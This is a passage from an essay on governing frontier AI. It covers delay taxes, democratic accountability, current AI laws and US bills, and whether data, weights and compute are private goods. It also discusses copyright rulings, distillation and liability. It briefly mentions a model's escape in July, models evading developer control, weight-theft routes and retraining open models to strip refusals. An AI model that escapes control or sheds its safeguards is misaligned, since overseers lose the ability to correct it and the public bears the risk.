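Here *Q* is the quality of the new technology, *g* is its growth rate, and ρ is the discount rate. The total damage is δ times *Q*, of which the firm bears γ times *Q*. If a disaster would do damage worth four times an industry's output and firms would bear half of that, then with the paper's other figures the tax starts at about 71% of output in the slow-growth case. In the fast-growth case it starts at five times output, which amounts to a ban. The two cases differ only by 1.2 percentage points of growth, so anybody who uses this model to set an actual tax is relying heavily on a guess about growth.

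The more robust lesson is that the order in which industries adopt AI matters. A single tax on all industries can delay adoption, but the firms with the least to lose will still adopt first, and they may be the ones that put the public most at risk. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI disinformation, which could be profitable for a social media platform but disastrous for democracy. They show that a government can do better than leaving firms alone if it lets low-risk industries adopt freely and keeps the technology out of the riskiest ones until enough time has passed.

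The most questionable assumption in the case for delay is that people learn about the danger equally fast whether or not they use the technology. Gans (2024) showed that the case weakens, and can reverse, if people discover harms by using AI. Delay then postpones those discoveries, so it is often better to adopt quickly, especially where people can reverse the decision later. This reasoning probably applies to bad medical advice or biased hiring software, where early mistakes are small and instructive, but it applies poorly to a pandemic. Developers can also learn a good deal from tests and a limited release, without exposing everyone.

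A regulator may not know how developers learn about these risks. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) therefore looks for the rule with the best guaranteed result however they learn. The fairly simple answer is a fixed tax on risky research combined with a hard limit on how much a developer may experiment.

### A say for people who bear the risk

Some people would object to a developer's executives deciding alone, even if the executives always made the best choice. The political scientist Robert Dahl stated the principle behind this objection in *After the Revolution?* (1970), which is that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to take part in that government. Morris Cohen had argued that people who own things others depend on also govern those others to some degree. If Cohen was right, Dahl's principle also applies to frontier developers.

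Shareholders' votes in a company depend on how many shares they hold, so a rich investor can have a million votes while the patients in a hospital that depends on the company's software have none. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg's shares carry extra votes, so all the other shareholders together can't outvote him.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick gave a reason to doubt the principle that people affected by a decision should have a say in it. If four men propose to a woman, her answer affects all of them deeply, but nobody thinks they should get a vote on it. His example doesn't refute the narrower principle that people should have a say in decisions that endanger them. The woman imposes no risk on her suitors by refusing them, whereas a firm that stores explosives in a city puts its neighbors at risk. Releasing a model that could help somebody build a weapon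 is closer to storing explosives. The narrower principle supports public rules about dangerous models, but not a public vote on what a chatbot costs or how polite it is.

A government gives a say only to its own people. An American law could decide which models a Kenyan hospital can use without any Kenyan having voted on it. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the US Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, noted in a piece for Brookings, a research institute, that AI's effects are local and national, while the power to cause them is global. National rules give more of the people affected by AI a say than a company's board does, but not all of them.

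Wheeler is also one of the most persistent critics of self-regulation. *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, published in September 2026, called for ways to ensure that AI labs decide in the public interest. Wheeler's earlier article, *The empty national AI policy framework*, gives the reasoning: "Power does not regulate itself." It argued that AI will have rules in any case, written either by the companies that hold the power or by democratic institutions. Without government action, accountability stays voluntary. This is a strong objection to relying on company policies, which the company can rewrite. It also applies to governments, which hold power too and need something to restrain them.

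The officials who write detailed rules aren't elected, so the public's influence depends on the procedure for making those rules. An American agency that issues binding rules must normally publish a draft, accept comments from anyone and explain its final decision. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that this process also gives the agency some protection from the companies it regulates. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, want to go further by giving a formal role to civil society, creators, users and other people AI affects.

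According to Lawfare, 80% of American adults think the government should regulate AI safety even if progress slows. This support gives the government a mandate to act, but it does not settle which rules to write.

### Standards, visibility and enforcement

*Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, argued that a government needs safety standards, a way to see what developers are doing, and a way to make them comply. Most later proposals have used these three elements. Its authors came from universities, research institutes and companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

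A legal duty to be "safe" means little until somebody defines the word. The 2023 paper proposed that developers assess a model's dangers before releasing it, allow outsiders to examine it, let the results determine whether and how they release it, and keep watching for new risks afterwards. A standard turns each of these steps into something an inspector can check. For example, it can specify which tests a developer must run to see whether a model helps people make biological weapons, and what result counts as a failure.

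Visibility means the regulator learns what developers are doing without relying on the news. Developers might have to register, give notice of large training runs, and report test results and incidents. Legal protection for whistleblowers also helps, because employees often know about a problem long before outsiders do.

Enforcement can start with a public warning and rise through fines to an order to withdraw a model. The strictest version is a license, which a developer needs before it can release a model, whereas under a system of fines it may release the model unless the regulator steps in. This difference matters most when the regulator is slow, because the public bears the risk in the meantime unless a license requirement makes the developer wait.

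The original FRONTIER Act, a US House bill from July 2026, shows how binding rules could work together. A developer would have to write a framework explaining how it finds and reduces catastrophic risks. The largest developers would also have to hire a government-licensed private auditor who could see their unredacted records at any time. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Trahan, an auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then consider an emergency order. A developer that broke the auditing rules could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day.

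### The laws in force

Legislators have so far preferred disclosure to advance approval, except in China.

| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Penalty | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Anyone who puts such a model on the EU market, with more duties for the most capable models | Technical documents, a copyright policy, a public summary of training data; for the most capable models, also testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | No advance approval, but the European Commission can have a model restricted or recalled |
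| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, with most duties on those with revenue above $500 million | A public safety framework, a report with each new model, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Up to $1 million per violation | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Much the same as California, with incident reports due within 72 hours | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | None |
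| China's interim measures on generative AI | Services offered to the public in mainland China | Lawful training data, control of banned content, a security assessment and registration for services that could influence public opinion | Warnings, suspension of the service, penalties under other laws | Yes, by refusing registration |

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The European Commission gained the power to fine these developers a year later. The Act classes the most capable models as carrying "systemic risk", based mainly on the amount of compute used to train them. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which several American companies have signed. The EU has delayed other parts of the Act, mainly those on high-risk uses.

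California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law lets a large developer write its own safety framework but requires the developer to follow it, which turns a voluntary commitment into a binding one. The state's attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its framework. A developer can still comply by writing an undemanding framework and following it.

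For a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $300 million. California's would be $1 million per violation, which is 0.01% of that revenue.

California and New York both considered stronger rules. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to assess risks and build in safeguards, subject to outside audits, before they released a model. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee developers. In 2025 New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act with a similar ban and fines of up to $30 million, but Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated a weaker version. Both states kept the duties that help the public find out about a danger but dropped the ban. If the argument from irreversibility is right, the ban was more important, because it would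 have applied before the danger spread.

China's measures date from August 2023. They cover services for the public, so they don't apply to a company that builds a model only for its own use. Regulators test chatbots, largely for politically forbidden content, before registering them. China therefore has the strictest approval process of the four, but its example does little to support the argument about giving people a say, because the people subject to the rules can't vote out the government that makes them.

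The United States has no federal law of this kind. When the government suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in 2026, it had to use export controls, which Congress wrote to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign buyers.

### The bills before Congress

Members of Congress have moved quickly toward stronger proposals. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It borrowed much from the state laws but would have stopped states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In July they introduced its safety provisions separately as the FRONTIER Act.

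*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main bills that existed by December, none of which has passed. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift.

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. It relies on independent auditors and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte hasn't formally joined it. The July text, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the U.S. House of Representatives, defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in one of several listed ways, to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. One of the listed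 ways is helping somebody develop a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon.

The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff of California, would create a full licensing system. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organizations would test the models. Hashim and colleagues see this as putting the Trump administration's current practice into law.

The SAFE AI Act has the widest reach of the three bills. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline in November and a full discussion draft on December 2. Maloy is a Republican, so the bill is the only bipartisan one. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models against federal standards before the companies used or sold them. Because this includes testing before internal use, the bill covers the kind of escape that happened in July. The Commerce Secretary could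 block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The government could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of AI research. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, developers that broke the rules would face civil penalties.

Jacobs said the point was for safety never to depend "on a company's promise", but for a while it still would. Although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, most of the bill would not take effect for 18 months. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview only eight months before the draft appeared, so several generations of models could come out before the main rules applied.

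A smaller bill, the AI Kill Switch Act from Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, deals only with emergencies. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow them down, suspend them or shut them off. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to act against a system that might cause catastrophic harm, but such an order could not stop other people from running copies of published weights.

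### Developers that ask for rules

Some of the companies these bills would regulate have asked for binding rules, and their requests have changed over time. Microsoft's 2023 plan was among the strictest. The company proposed licenses for powerful models and the data centers that train them, and asked developers to give notice of large training runs. Operators of critical infrastructure would have "safety brakes" to cut off an AI system that misbehaved. But Microsoft tied outside testing to the license, proposed no separate system of audits, and left open how to reconcile security with openly published models, as Pielemeier and colleagues note.

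According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI also called for licensing in 2023. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law is more modest. It accepts in principle that "democratic governments—not private companies acting alone—must ultimately determine the rules". It would require developers to submit every frontier model to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department, for evaluation before release. But Khan shows that the center could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if the center missed its deadline. The blueprint also doesn't define the "severe risk" that triggers many of its duties, and it covers liability for severe harm with only a single general principle.

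OpenAI wants a federal law to replace state laws on the same risks. Khan's larger worry is that Congress could override the state laws before anyone has worked out how to measure a risk such as loss of control. For a time, developers would then face no working rules from either level of government.

By mid-July the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a plan for outside testing of models before release and a single body that could restrict access to those it judged too dangerous. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they disagreed on how much power to give the federal government. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block a release outright.

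Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. The draft would also override some state laws and let labs pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. To keep evaluators independent, Anthropic's earlier framework had included assigning them to labs at random.

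Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic had already told Politico, which obtained the draft, that the bill represents proposals the company has advocated since June.

A company's lawyers could easily argue that a 5% chance of a permanent loss isn't "imminent", even though it was more than enough reason to wait a year in the example above. The July version of the FRONTIER Act has a similar problem, since its auditors had to refer a model to the Secretary only when they judged the risk imminent. A regulator that has to wait until harm is close can respond to an emergency, but it can't make a developer investigate beforehand whether one will occur.

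## Are data, models and compute private goods?

Of data, models and compute, only compute closely resembles a private good, which is rival and excludable, like a loaf of bread. The case for letting owners govern AI starts from the premise that all three are private goods.

### Data that many firms can use at once

Copying a data set leaves the original intact. The economist Diane Coyle contrasts data with an apple, which can be eaten only once. In *Common governance of data* (2020), she explains that a holder can shut other people out only by legal or technical means, so data are "only artificially scarce". Garrido-Merchán points out that the labor and machines needed to store, document and check a data set are rival even when its contents are not. That is a good reason to pay the people who do this work, but it doesn't make the data run out.

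Unlike a pasture, data can't be used up, so restricting access to it shuts out people whose use would have taken nothing from anyone. Jones and Tonetti (2020), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, tried to work out how large this loss is and who should own data to keep it small.

In their model, firms make products from labor and data, and every sale produces new data, as every mile a Tesla drives produces a record of driving. The data a firm can learn from are

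*D* = [α*x* + (1 − α)*zN*]*Y*

where *Y* is the firm's output, *x* is the share of its own data that it uses, *z* is the share of other firms' data that it can get, *N* is the number of firms and α is the weight on its own data. Suppose there are 100 firms and α is one half. A firm that uses all its own data and nobody else's has 0.5 units of data for each unit of output. If it could also get 10% of everyone else's, it would have 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 100 = 5.5 units, or 11 times as much. With the paper's main estimate of how much data matter to production, it would then produce about 17% more with the same workers.

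But a firm that sells its data helps competitors replace it. Its shareholders lose much more from this than society does, because the newcomer keeps making the product. Firms that own data therefore sell too little of it. They also use all the data they collect about their own customers, since they give no weight to those customers' privacy. Jones and Tonetti's 2019 working paper reports the following results for its main example.

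| Who controls the data | Share of its own data a firm uses | Share other firms can use | Welfare, compared with the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ideal planner | 56% | 56% | 100% |
| Consumers | 49% | 49% | 99.5% |
| Firms | 100% | 13% | 92.5% |
| Firms, with sales banned | 100% | 0% | 39.6% |

A figure of 92.5% means that people are as well off as they would be in the ideal case with 7.5% less to consume. The ban does so much damage because each firm can learn only from its own customers, so incomes start lower and grow by 0.67% a year instead of 0.79%. Consumer ownership works well because consumers care about their privacy but have no reason to protect one firm from another. Across a wide range of assumptions, it was usually several percent better than ownership by firms and never more than 0.7% worse.

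The working paper offers these figures as an illustration, so the size of the gaps shouldn't be taken too seriously. The ranking also depends on the assumption that consumers can't promise to sell their data to only one company. If they could, Tesla might offer a discount in return for exclusive rights, and the hoarding would start again. Jones and Tonetti describe something close to this in *Consumers should own their data*, where they say that people already pay for Gmail and Teslas partly by handing over exclusive rights to their data. *Is data nonrivalrous*, an article from CGO, a research center at Utah State University, objects that the conclusions depend on how the working paper defines data and rivalry.

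The result is also difficult to apply to AI because the model treats data as a by-product of selling something else. That is true of driving records and chatbot conversations, but not of novels. Somebody has to spend a year writing a novel, and may not do so if every developer can take it for free. The case for wide sharing is therefore stronger for a car's sensor readings than for books.

### When one person's data describes another

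Giving people ownership of their data also doesn't solve the problem that data about one person often reveal something about someone else. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) shows why this makes the market price of data misleading, starting with the case of two users and one platform.

Suppose Ann and Beth are identical twins, and a company wants to predict their health. Complete information about either twin is worth $100 to the company. Ann would give up her privacy for $50, but Beth would want $300. If neither twin's data revealed anything about the other, the company would buy Ann's for between $50 and $100 and leave Beth alone, and nobody would have reason to complain.

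Now suppose that each twin's data reveal 90% of what there is to know about the other. If Ann sells, Beth has only a tenth of her privacy left to protect, so she will sell for $30. If Beth sells, Ann also has only a tenth left, so her price falls to $5. The company gets both twins' data for $35, while the twins lose privacy they value at $350.

The company gains $165 and the twins together lose $315, a net loss of $150. If each twin's data revealed 99% of the information about the other, the company would pay only $3.50 for both sales. In this example Beth values her privacy more than the company values her data, but she sells because her sister's sale has left her so little to protect. Such low prices are therefore poor evidence that users don't care about privacy, though people often treat them that way.

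The twins could agree to hold out, but the company could break the agreement by offering Ann slightly more than $50. Beth might then pay Ann to refuse, since Ann's sale alone would cost Beth $270. Two sisters could probably manage this kind of bargain, which Coase described, but millions of users with overlapping data could not, because none would know whom to pay.

The market sometimes produces a good result. If Beth valued her privacy at $60, both sales would be worth making, though the twins would still get only $11 between them. The damage occurs when information about people with a lot to hide, or a good reason to hide it, leaks through people with neither. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem and may make it worse. A tax set separately for each person would solve it in theory but is impractical. They suggest an intermediary that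 would remove the part of each person's data that describes other people before passing on the rest.

Jones and Tonetti worry that owners share too little data, and Acemoglu and colleagues worry that they share too much. Both can be right about different data. A record of how a car brakes in the rain is useful to every carmaker and reveals little about other people, while a genome or a group chat reveals a lot about relatives or friends. In both cases, private property fails in its purpose of making owners take proper account of everyone their decisions affect.

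### What courts have decided about training data

Data may have no clear legal owner, because several parties can have claims over the same page. In *Who Owns Generative AI Training Data*, Botero Arcila finds three kinds of claim over the material that developers collect: privacy rights, copyright, and websites' terms of service. A forum post may contain one person's medical history and another's poem, on a site whose owner charges developers for access. In 2023 Italy's privacy regulator temporarily banned ChatGPT because it thought OpenAI had no legal basis for its mass collection of personal data.

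Most of the lawsuits are about copyright. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reports that American courts had not settled the matter by November 2026. Developers rely on fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original.

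Two judges in California applied this test within days of each other in June 2025. *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) concerned millions of books that Anthropic had downloaded from pirate sites, and others that it had bought in print and scanned. According to *Anthropic AI decision on copyright fair use* (Sookman, 2025), Judge William Alsup held that training the company's Claude models on books was "exceedingly transformative" and therefore fair. He also held that scanning the printed books was fair, because Anthropic only replaced its own copies with more convenient ones, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not.

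Under this ruling, an author can insist that a developer pay for a copy of a book but can't charge extra for training on it. A developer that buys a second-hand paperback can scan it and train on it without further permission. The author's power to exclude therefore doesn't extend to training, which is the use that matters for governing AI.

The other judge, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but mainly because the authors argued their case poorly. Alsup had compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write. Chhabria thought this a bad comparison because a model, unlike a schoolchild, lets anyone produce endless competing books in almost no time. On his view, training will often be illegal if authors can show that a model floods the market for their work. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* stresses that each decision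 rested on the evidence in its own case, so a better-prepared group of authors could still win.

Anthropic settled the claims over its library of pirated books for $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of about 500,000 books, and a judge gave final approval in July 2026. The Korea Times' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) reports that this is the largest known settlement of an American copyright case, but that damages at trial could have reached hundreds of billions of dollars. The settlement compensates for piracy and sets no price for training, so a company that buys its books has no reason to pay a similar amount.

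In September 2026, the Third Circuit ruled for the copyright owner in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*. ROSS, a startup, had built a search engine for lawyers. Its contractor wrote about 25,000 memos to train it, each pairing a legal question with passages from court opinions. The opinions were free for anyone to use, but the contractor took many of the questions from headnotes, the short summaries that Thomson Reuters' editors write for its Westlaw service. The court held that copyright protects the headnotes and that ROSS's copying was not fair use, because ROSS had set out to compete directly with Westlaw by using them for much the same purpose.

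People disagree about how far the Third Circuit's ruling in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS reaches. ROSS's tool only returned passages from existing opinions, and the court stressed that it was not generative AI. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, thinks the reasoning threatens chatbots anyway. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects to the ruling itself, arguing that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies copyright to wording when an idea can be expressed in very few ways. Lawyers expect other courts to test the decision almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The ruling will probably help owners most against a developer that sells a substitute for what it copied.

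In the European Union, by contrast, a 2019 copyright directive lets anyone mine text and data that they can lawfully access, unless the rights holder has opted out. In November 2025 a Munich court decided that this exception did not protect OpenAI, whose models had memorized the lyrics of nine German songs and could repeat them on request. The court treated the lyrics inside the model as unauthorized copies. A week earlier, on different facts and under a different statute, the High Court in London had decided that the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, contained no copies of the photographs used to train it. If the Munich court is right, part of a developer's model may belong to songwriters.

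### Weights are private only while they are secret

Like data, a model's weights are nonrival, because copying them leaves the developer's copy working as before. Each person who runs a copy does need chips, however. A frontier model looks like private property because almost nobody outside the company has a copy.

The law supports this secrecy, but companies still have to maintain it. A company that takes reasonable steps to protect a trade secret can sue someone who steals it, or a competitor that knowingly uses the stolen secret. It has no claim against someone who works out the same thing independently. Once the secret is widely known, the protection ends, even if the company wins damages from the person who leaked it.

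Copyright would be more useful because it survives publication and binds everyone. But American copyright law requires a human author and some creativity. In 1991 the Supreme Court denied protection to the listings in a telephone directory because hard work alone is not enough. The Third Circuit found a "creative spark" in ROSS's case because editors had chosen what to put in each headnote. A training algorithm, not an engineer, sets a model's billions of weights, through tiny adjustments that make its predictions slightly better. A developer can argue that the weights result from its staff's creative choices in selecting the data and designing the training. The argument is reasonable, but relying on it to protect a model that cost a billion dollars would be risky.

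This doubt matters most for open-weight models. A license based on copyright binds anyone who copies the model, while one that is only a contract binds just the people who agreed to it. If one of them passes the file to a stranger, the developer may have a claim against the person who shared it but not against the stranger.

Secrets of this kind are also easy to carry. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues at the research institute RAND listed 38 ways an attacker might steal a model's weights, from bribing an employee to tampering with hardware before delivery. Meta's first LLaMA model spread without a theft. Meta gave approved researchers access in late February 2023, and about a week later somebody posted the weights online for anyone to download. Meta could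 ask websites to remove the file, but it could no longer choose who used the model.

When a developer publishes weights deliberately, it gives up the same power in return for benefits such as customers, goodwill or free improvements by outsiders. The public can benefit too. A good medical model, once trained, could help every hospital in the world, and excluding any of them saves only chip time. But users can also retrain an open model to remove its refusals, and the developer won't know. Meta's Llama licenses required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. Meta could enforce that term because only a handful of companies are that large and all of them are well known. It has no comparable way to find a criminal running the model on one rented server.

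### Learning from a model without copying it

A developer can keep its weights secret and still lose much of their value. In distillation, a competitor sends a strong model many thousands of questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The competitor doesn't need the original weights, only the access that the developer sells to ordinary customers.

Training a model on another model's answers can be very cheap. In 2023 a team at Stanford University collected 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model for under $500 and used them to train a small LLaMA model for under $100. In the team's own blind comparison, the copy, called Alpaca, did about as well as the original. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) found that such models picked up the style of the stronger model but improved little on tasks that the examples didn't cover.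 To copy more than the style, a competitor needs examples of many more tasks, so it has to ask the original model far more questions and is more likely to be noticed.

In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Chinese officials had already answered this complaint in talks that July, reportedly by defending distillation as a standard technique. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes an unnamed American official who sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

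The Chinese officials have a point, since American developers routinely distill their own large models into smaller ones. The dispute is about whether a model's owner has consented. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use outputs to build competing models, but distillation isn't illegal in itself, so their main claim is for breach of contract. Such a claim is hard to press against a company abroad that bought access through a reseller under another name.

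American developers are also poorly placed to demand stronger copyright protection. They have argued in court that a model may learn from a book without the author's permission, and Zuckerberg applies the same principle to learning from other models. An author who lost to Anthropic could fairly ask why a chatbot's answers deserve better protection than a novel. Developers could cite the ROSS decision in reply, because a distiller usually wants to compete directly with the model it learns from. But ROSS had copied the work of human editors, and most chatbot answers have no human author to hold a copyright.

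The remaining defenses are technical. A developer can limit how many questions an account may ask, look for suspicious patterns, and hide the reasoning behind an answer, but all of these measures make the product a little worse for honest customers. A developer could stop distillation completely by keeping the model to itself, but then it couldn't sell access to it.

### Compute is the closest fit

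Of the three, only compute is both rival and easy to keep others from using. Its ownership is also clear. No one disputes that a company owns a building it paid for, whereas people do argue about whether a model's weights contain song lyrics.

A few companies own a great deal of compute. For 2026, Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* puts planned capital spending at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. The four spent about $410 billion in total in 2025. Some of this money goes to things other than AI chips, such as Amazon's warehouses, but very few organizations could spend even a tenth as much. The largest AI data center in operation in September 2026 was xAI's Colossus 2, whose computing equipment draws an estimated 946 megawatts, according to the research group Epoch AI's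 *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

Ownership of AI computing power is concentrated because a few companies keep buying chips, and a company that stops can quickly lose a strong position. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) estimates that the computing power of newly sold AI chips grows 2.5-fold a year. With steady growth at that rate, the past year's sales make up about 60% of all the computing power ever sold (1 − 1/2.5). A company that bought no chips for a year would therefore see its share of the total fall by more than half.

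Saying that the owner should govern AI doesn't always identify who should govern, because the chips may belong to one company and the model to another. OpenAI has trained its models largely in Microsoft's data centers, and Anthropic rents from Amazon and Google, which are also among its investors. In Grossman and Hart's terms, the cloud company holds the residual rights over the machines, and the developer holds them over the weights. If the developer wants to do something dangerous that the rental contract doesn't mention, both companies have some claim to decide.

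A cloud company's power over its customers is mostly the power to cut them off. In January 2021 Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network that it accused of failing to remove violent posts, and the site went offline. But cloud companies promise their customers privacy and generally don't inspect what runs on the machines, so Amazon may know that a customer is using 10,000 chips without knowing what for. A customer who loses access can also take a copy of its model's weights to another provider, if one has enough capacity.

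Owning compute gives much more control over training than over later use. Training a frontier model takes a huge number of chips working together for weeks or months. Few companies can supply them, which is also why regulators are interested in compute. Running a finished model for one user takes a small fraction of that compute, and once the weights are public, people can rent the machines for this from hundreds of companies or buy their own.

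### Owning a model without controlling it

| Layer | Is it rival? | Can the holder exclude people? | Who owns it in law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | No | Partly, through secrecy, contract, privacy law and copyright | Often several people, with conflicting claims |
| Weights | No, though running them takes compute | Yes while they are secret, hardly at all afterwards | The developer, mainly through trade secrecy |
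| Compute | Yes | Yes | The owner of the chips, who may rent them to the developer |

Compute is therefore a private good, and so are a model's weights as long as the developer keeps them secret, but data mostly is not. The clearest example is a model like Mythos Preview, which runs only on machines its developer controls.

An owner that can't keep people from using its model still owns it but can't govern its use. Meta still owned LLaMA after the leak, in the sense that it could have sued a large company for using the model without permission, but it couldn't stop anyone from running it at home. The argument that owners should decide how people use a model is of little use in such cases, because the owner's decision no longer changes what most people do.

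Supporters of ownership can reply that the law can make a good excludable even if it isn't naturally so. Inventions, like data, are easy to copy, but patent law made them property. An inventor publishes the design and in return gets the right, usually for 20 years, to stop others from making or selling it. A legislature could similarly create a new right in model weights or make it illegal to distill a model without permission.

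The new right would help a developer against an established competitor. If a factory makes a patented pump, the inventor can find the factory, buy the pump and take it apart. ROSS was just as visible because it advertised itself as an alternative to Westlaw, and the cost of the lawsuit helped put it out of business years before the appeal. Someone who runs a leaked model on a private machine to plan a cyberattack is much harder to find, and an infringement claim won't deter someone willing to attack a hospital. To enforce the new right against such people, the state would have to watch what they do on their own computers, which is far more intrusive than most proposals for regulating developers.

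Patents are also meant to keep people from using an invention only long enough for the inventor to earn back its cost, after which anyone may use it. But a developer that withholds a model because it is dangerous needs to keep people out for as long as the danger lasts.

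## Do owners bear the cost of the harm they cause?

Supporters of the market frame expect owners to be careful even when the damage would fall on other people. Victims can sue them, insurers can raise their premiums, customers can leave, and the people in charge do not want to cause a disaster. These pressures changed what several companies did in 2026, but they are weakest for the very large harms that people most want to prevent.

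### When lawsuits work better than rules

Shavell (1983) argued in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* that the choice between liability and safety regulation depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for all the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

Making a company pay for accidents lets it choose its own precautions, which makes sense if it understands the risk better than any official does. Frontier developers usually do, because they have the test results, training records and logs of their models' behavior. But they may still know too little, because nobody can yet predict with much confidence how a new model will behave in a situation it hasn't encountered before.

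Even a well-informed company has less reason to be careful if the harm it causes could cost more than it owns. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gave the example of a person with $30,000, who will treat a $100,000 liability just like a $30,000 one, since either would take everything. An electric company with $100 million in assets might likewise build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

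The leading AI developers are much richer than that. In September 2026 OpenAI was reportedly raising money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and Anthropic's leaked prospectus for a share sale described a path to more than $2 trillion, according to Basu. Either company could probably pay for a bad data breach. But if a court awarded $10 million for each death, damages for 200,000 deaths would total $2 trillion, and a pandemic could kill many more people than that. A valuation also reflects expected profits rather than available cash, and investors would expect very little profit from a company that had just helped to cause a pandemic. Anthropic warned in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and nobody would be left to bring a claim after an existential catastrophe.

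Many of those who cause harm are never sued. A hospital hit by a cyberattack may never learn whether the attacker used an AI model, or which one. If it does find out, the developer can argue that the attacker caused the harm. Some harms, such as a slow spread of false information, affect millions of people slightly, and none of them has enough at stake to hire a lawyer.

Lawsuits are expensive too. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) cites estimates that lawyers, courts and everyone's time cost a dollar or more for each dollar that victims receive. But lawsuits incur these costs only when somebody has been hurt, while a regulator has to pay its inspectors every year. That is a good reason not to inspect every business that uses a chatbot, but it matters much less for frontier developers because there are few of them.

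By these tests, liability works fairly well for a chatbot that gives bad tax advice, because the customer knows what happened and whom to sue, and the developer can pay. It works very badly for a pandemic that somebody started with a model's help. For the rest of the economy, Shavell similarly left ordinary accidents mainly to liability and argued for direct regulation of serious hazards to health and the environment. But regulators also lack knowledge, and Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, concluded that using both is generally best.

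### A developer that can lose only 20

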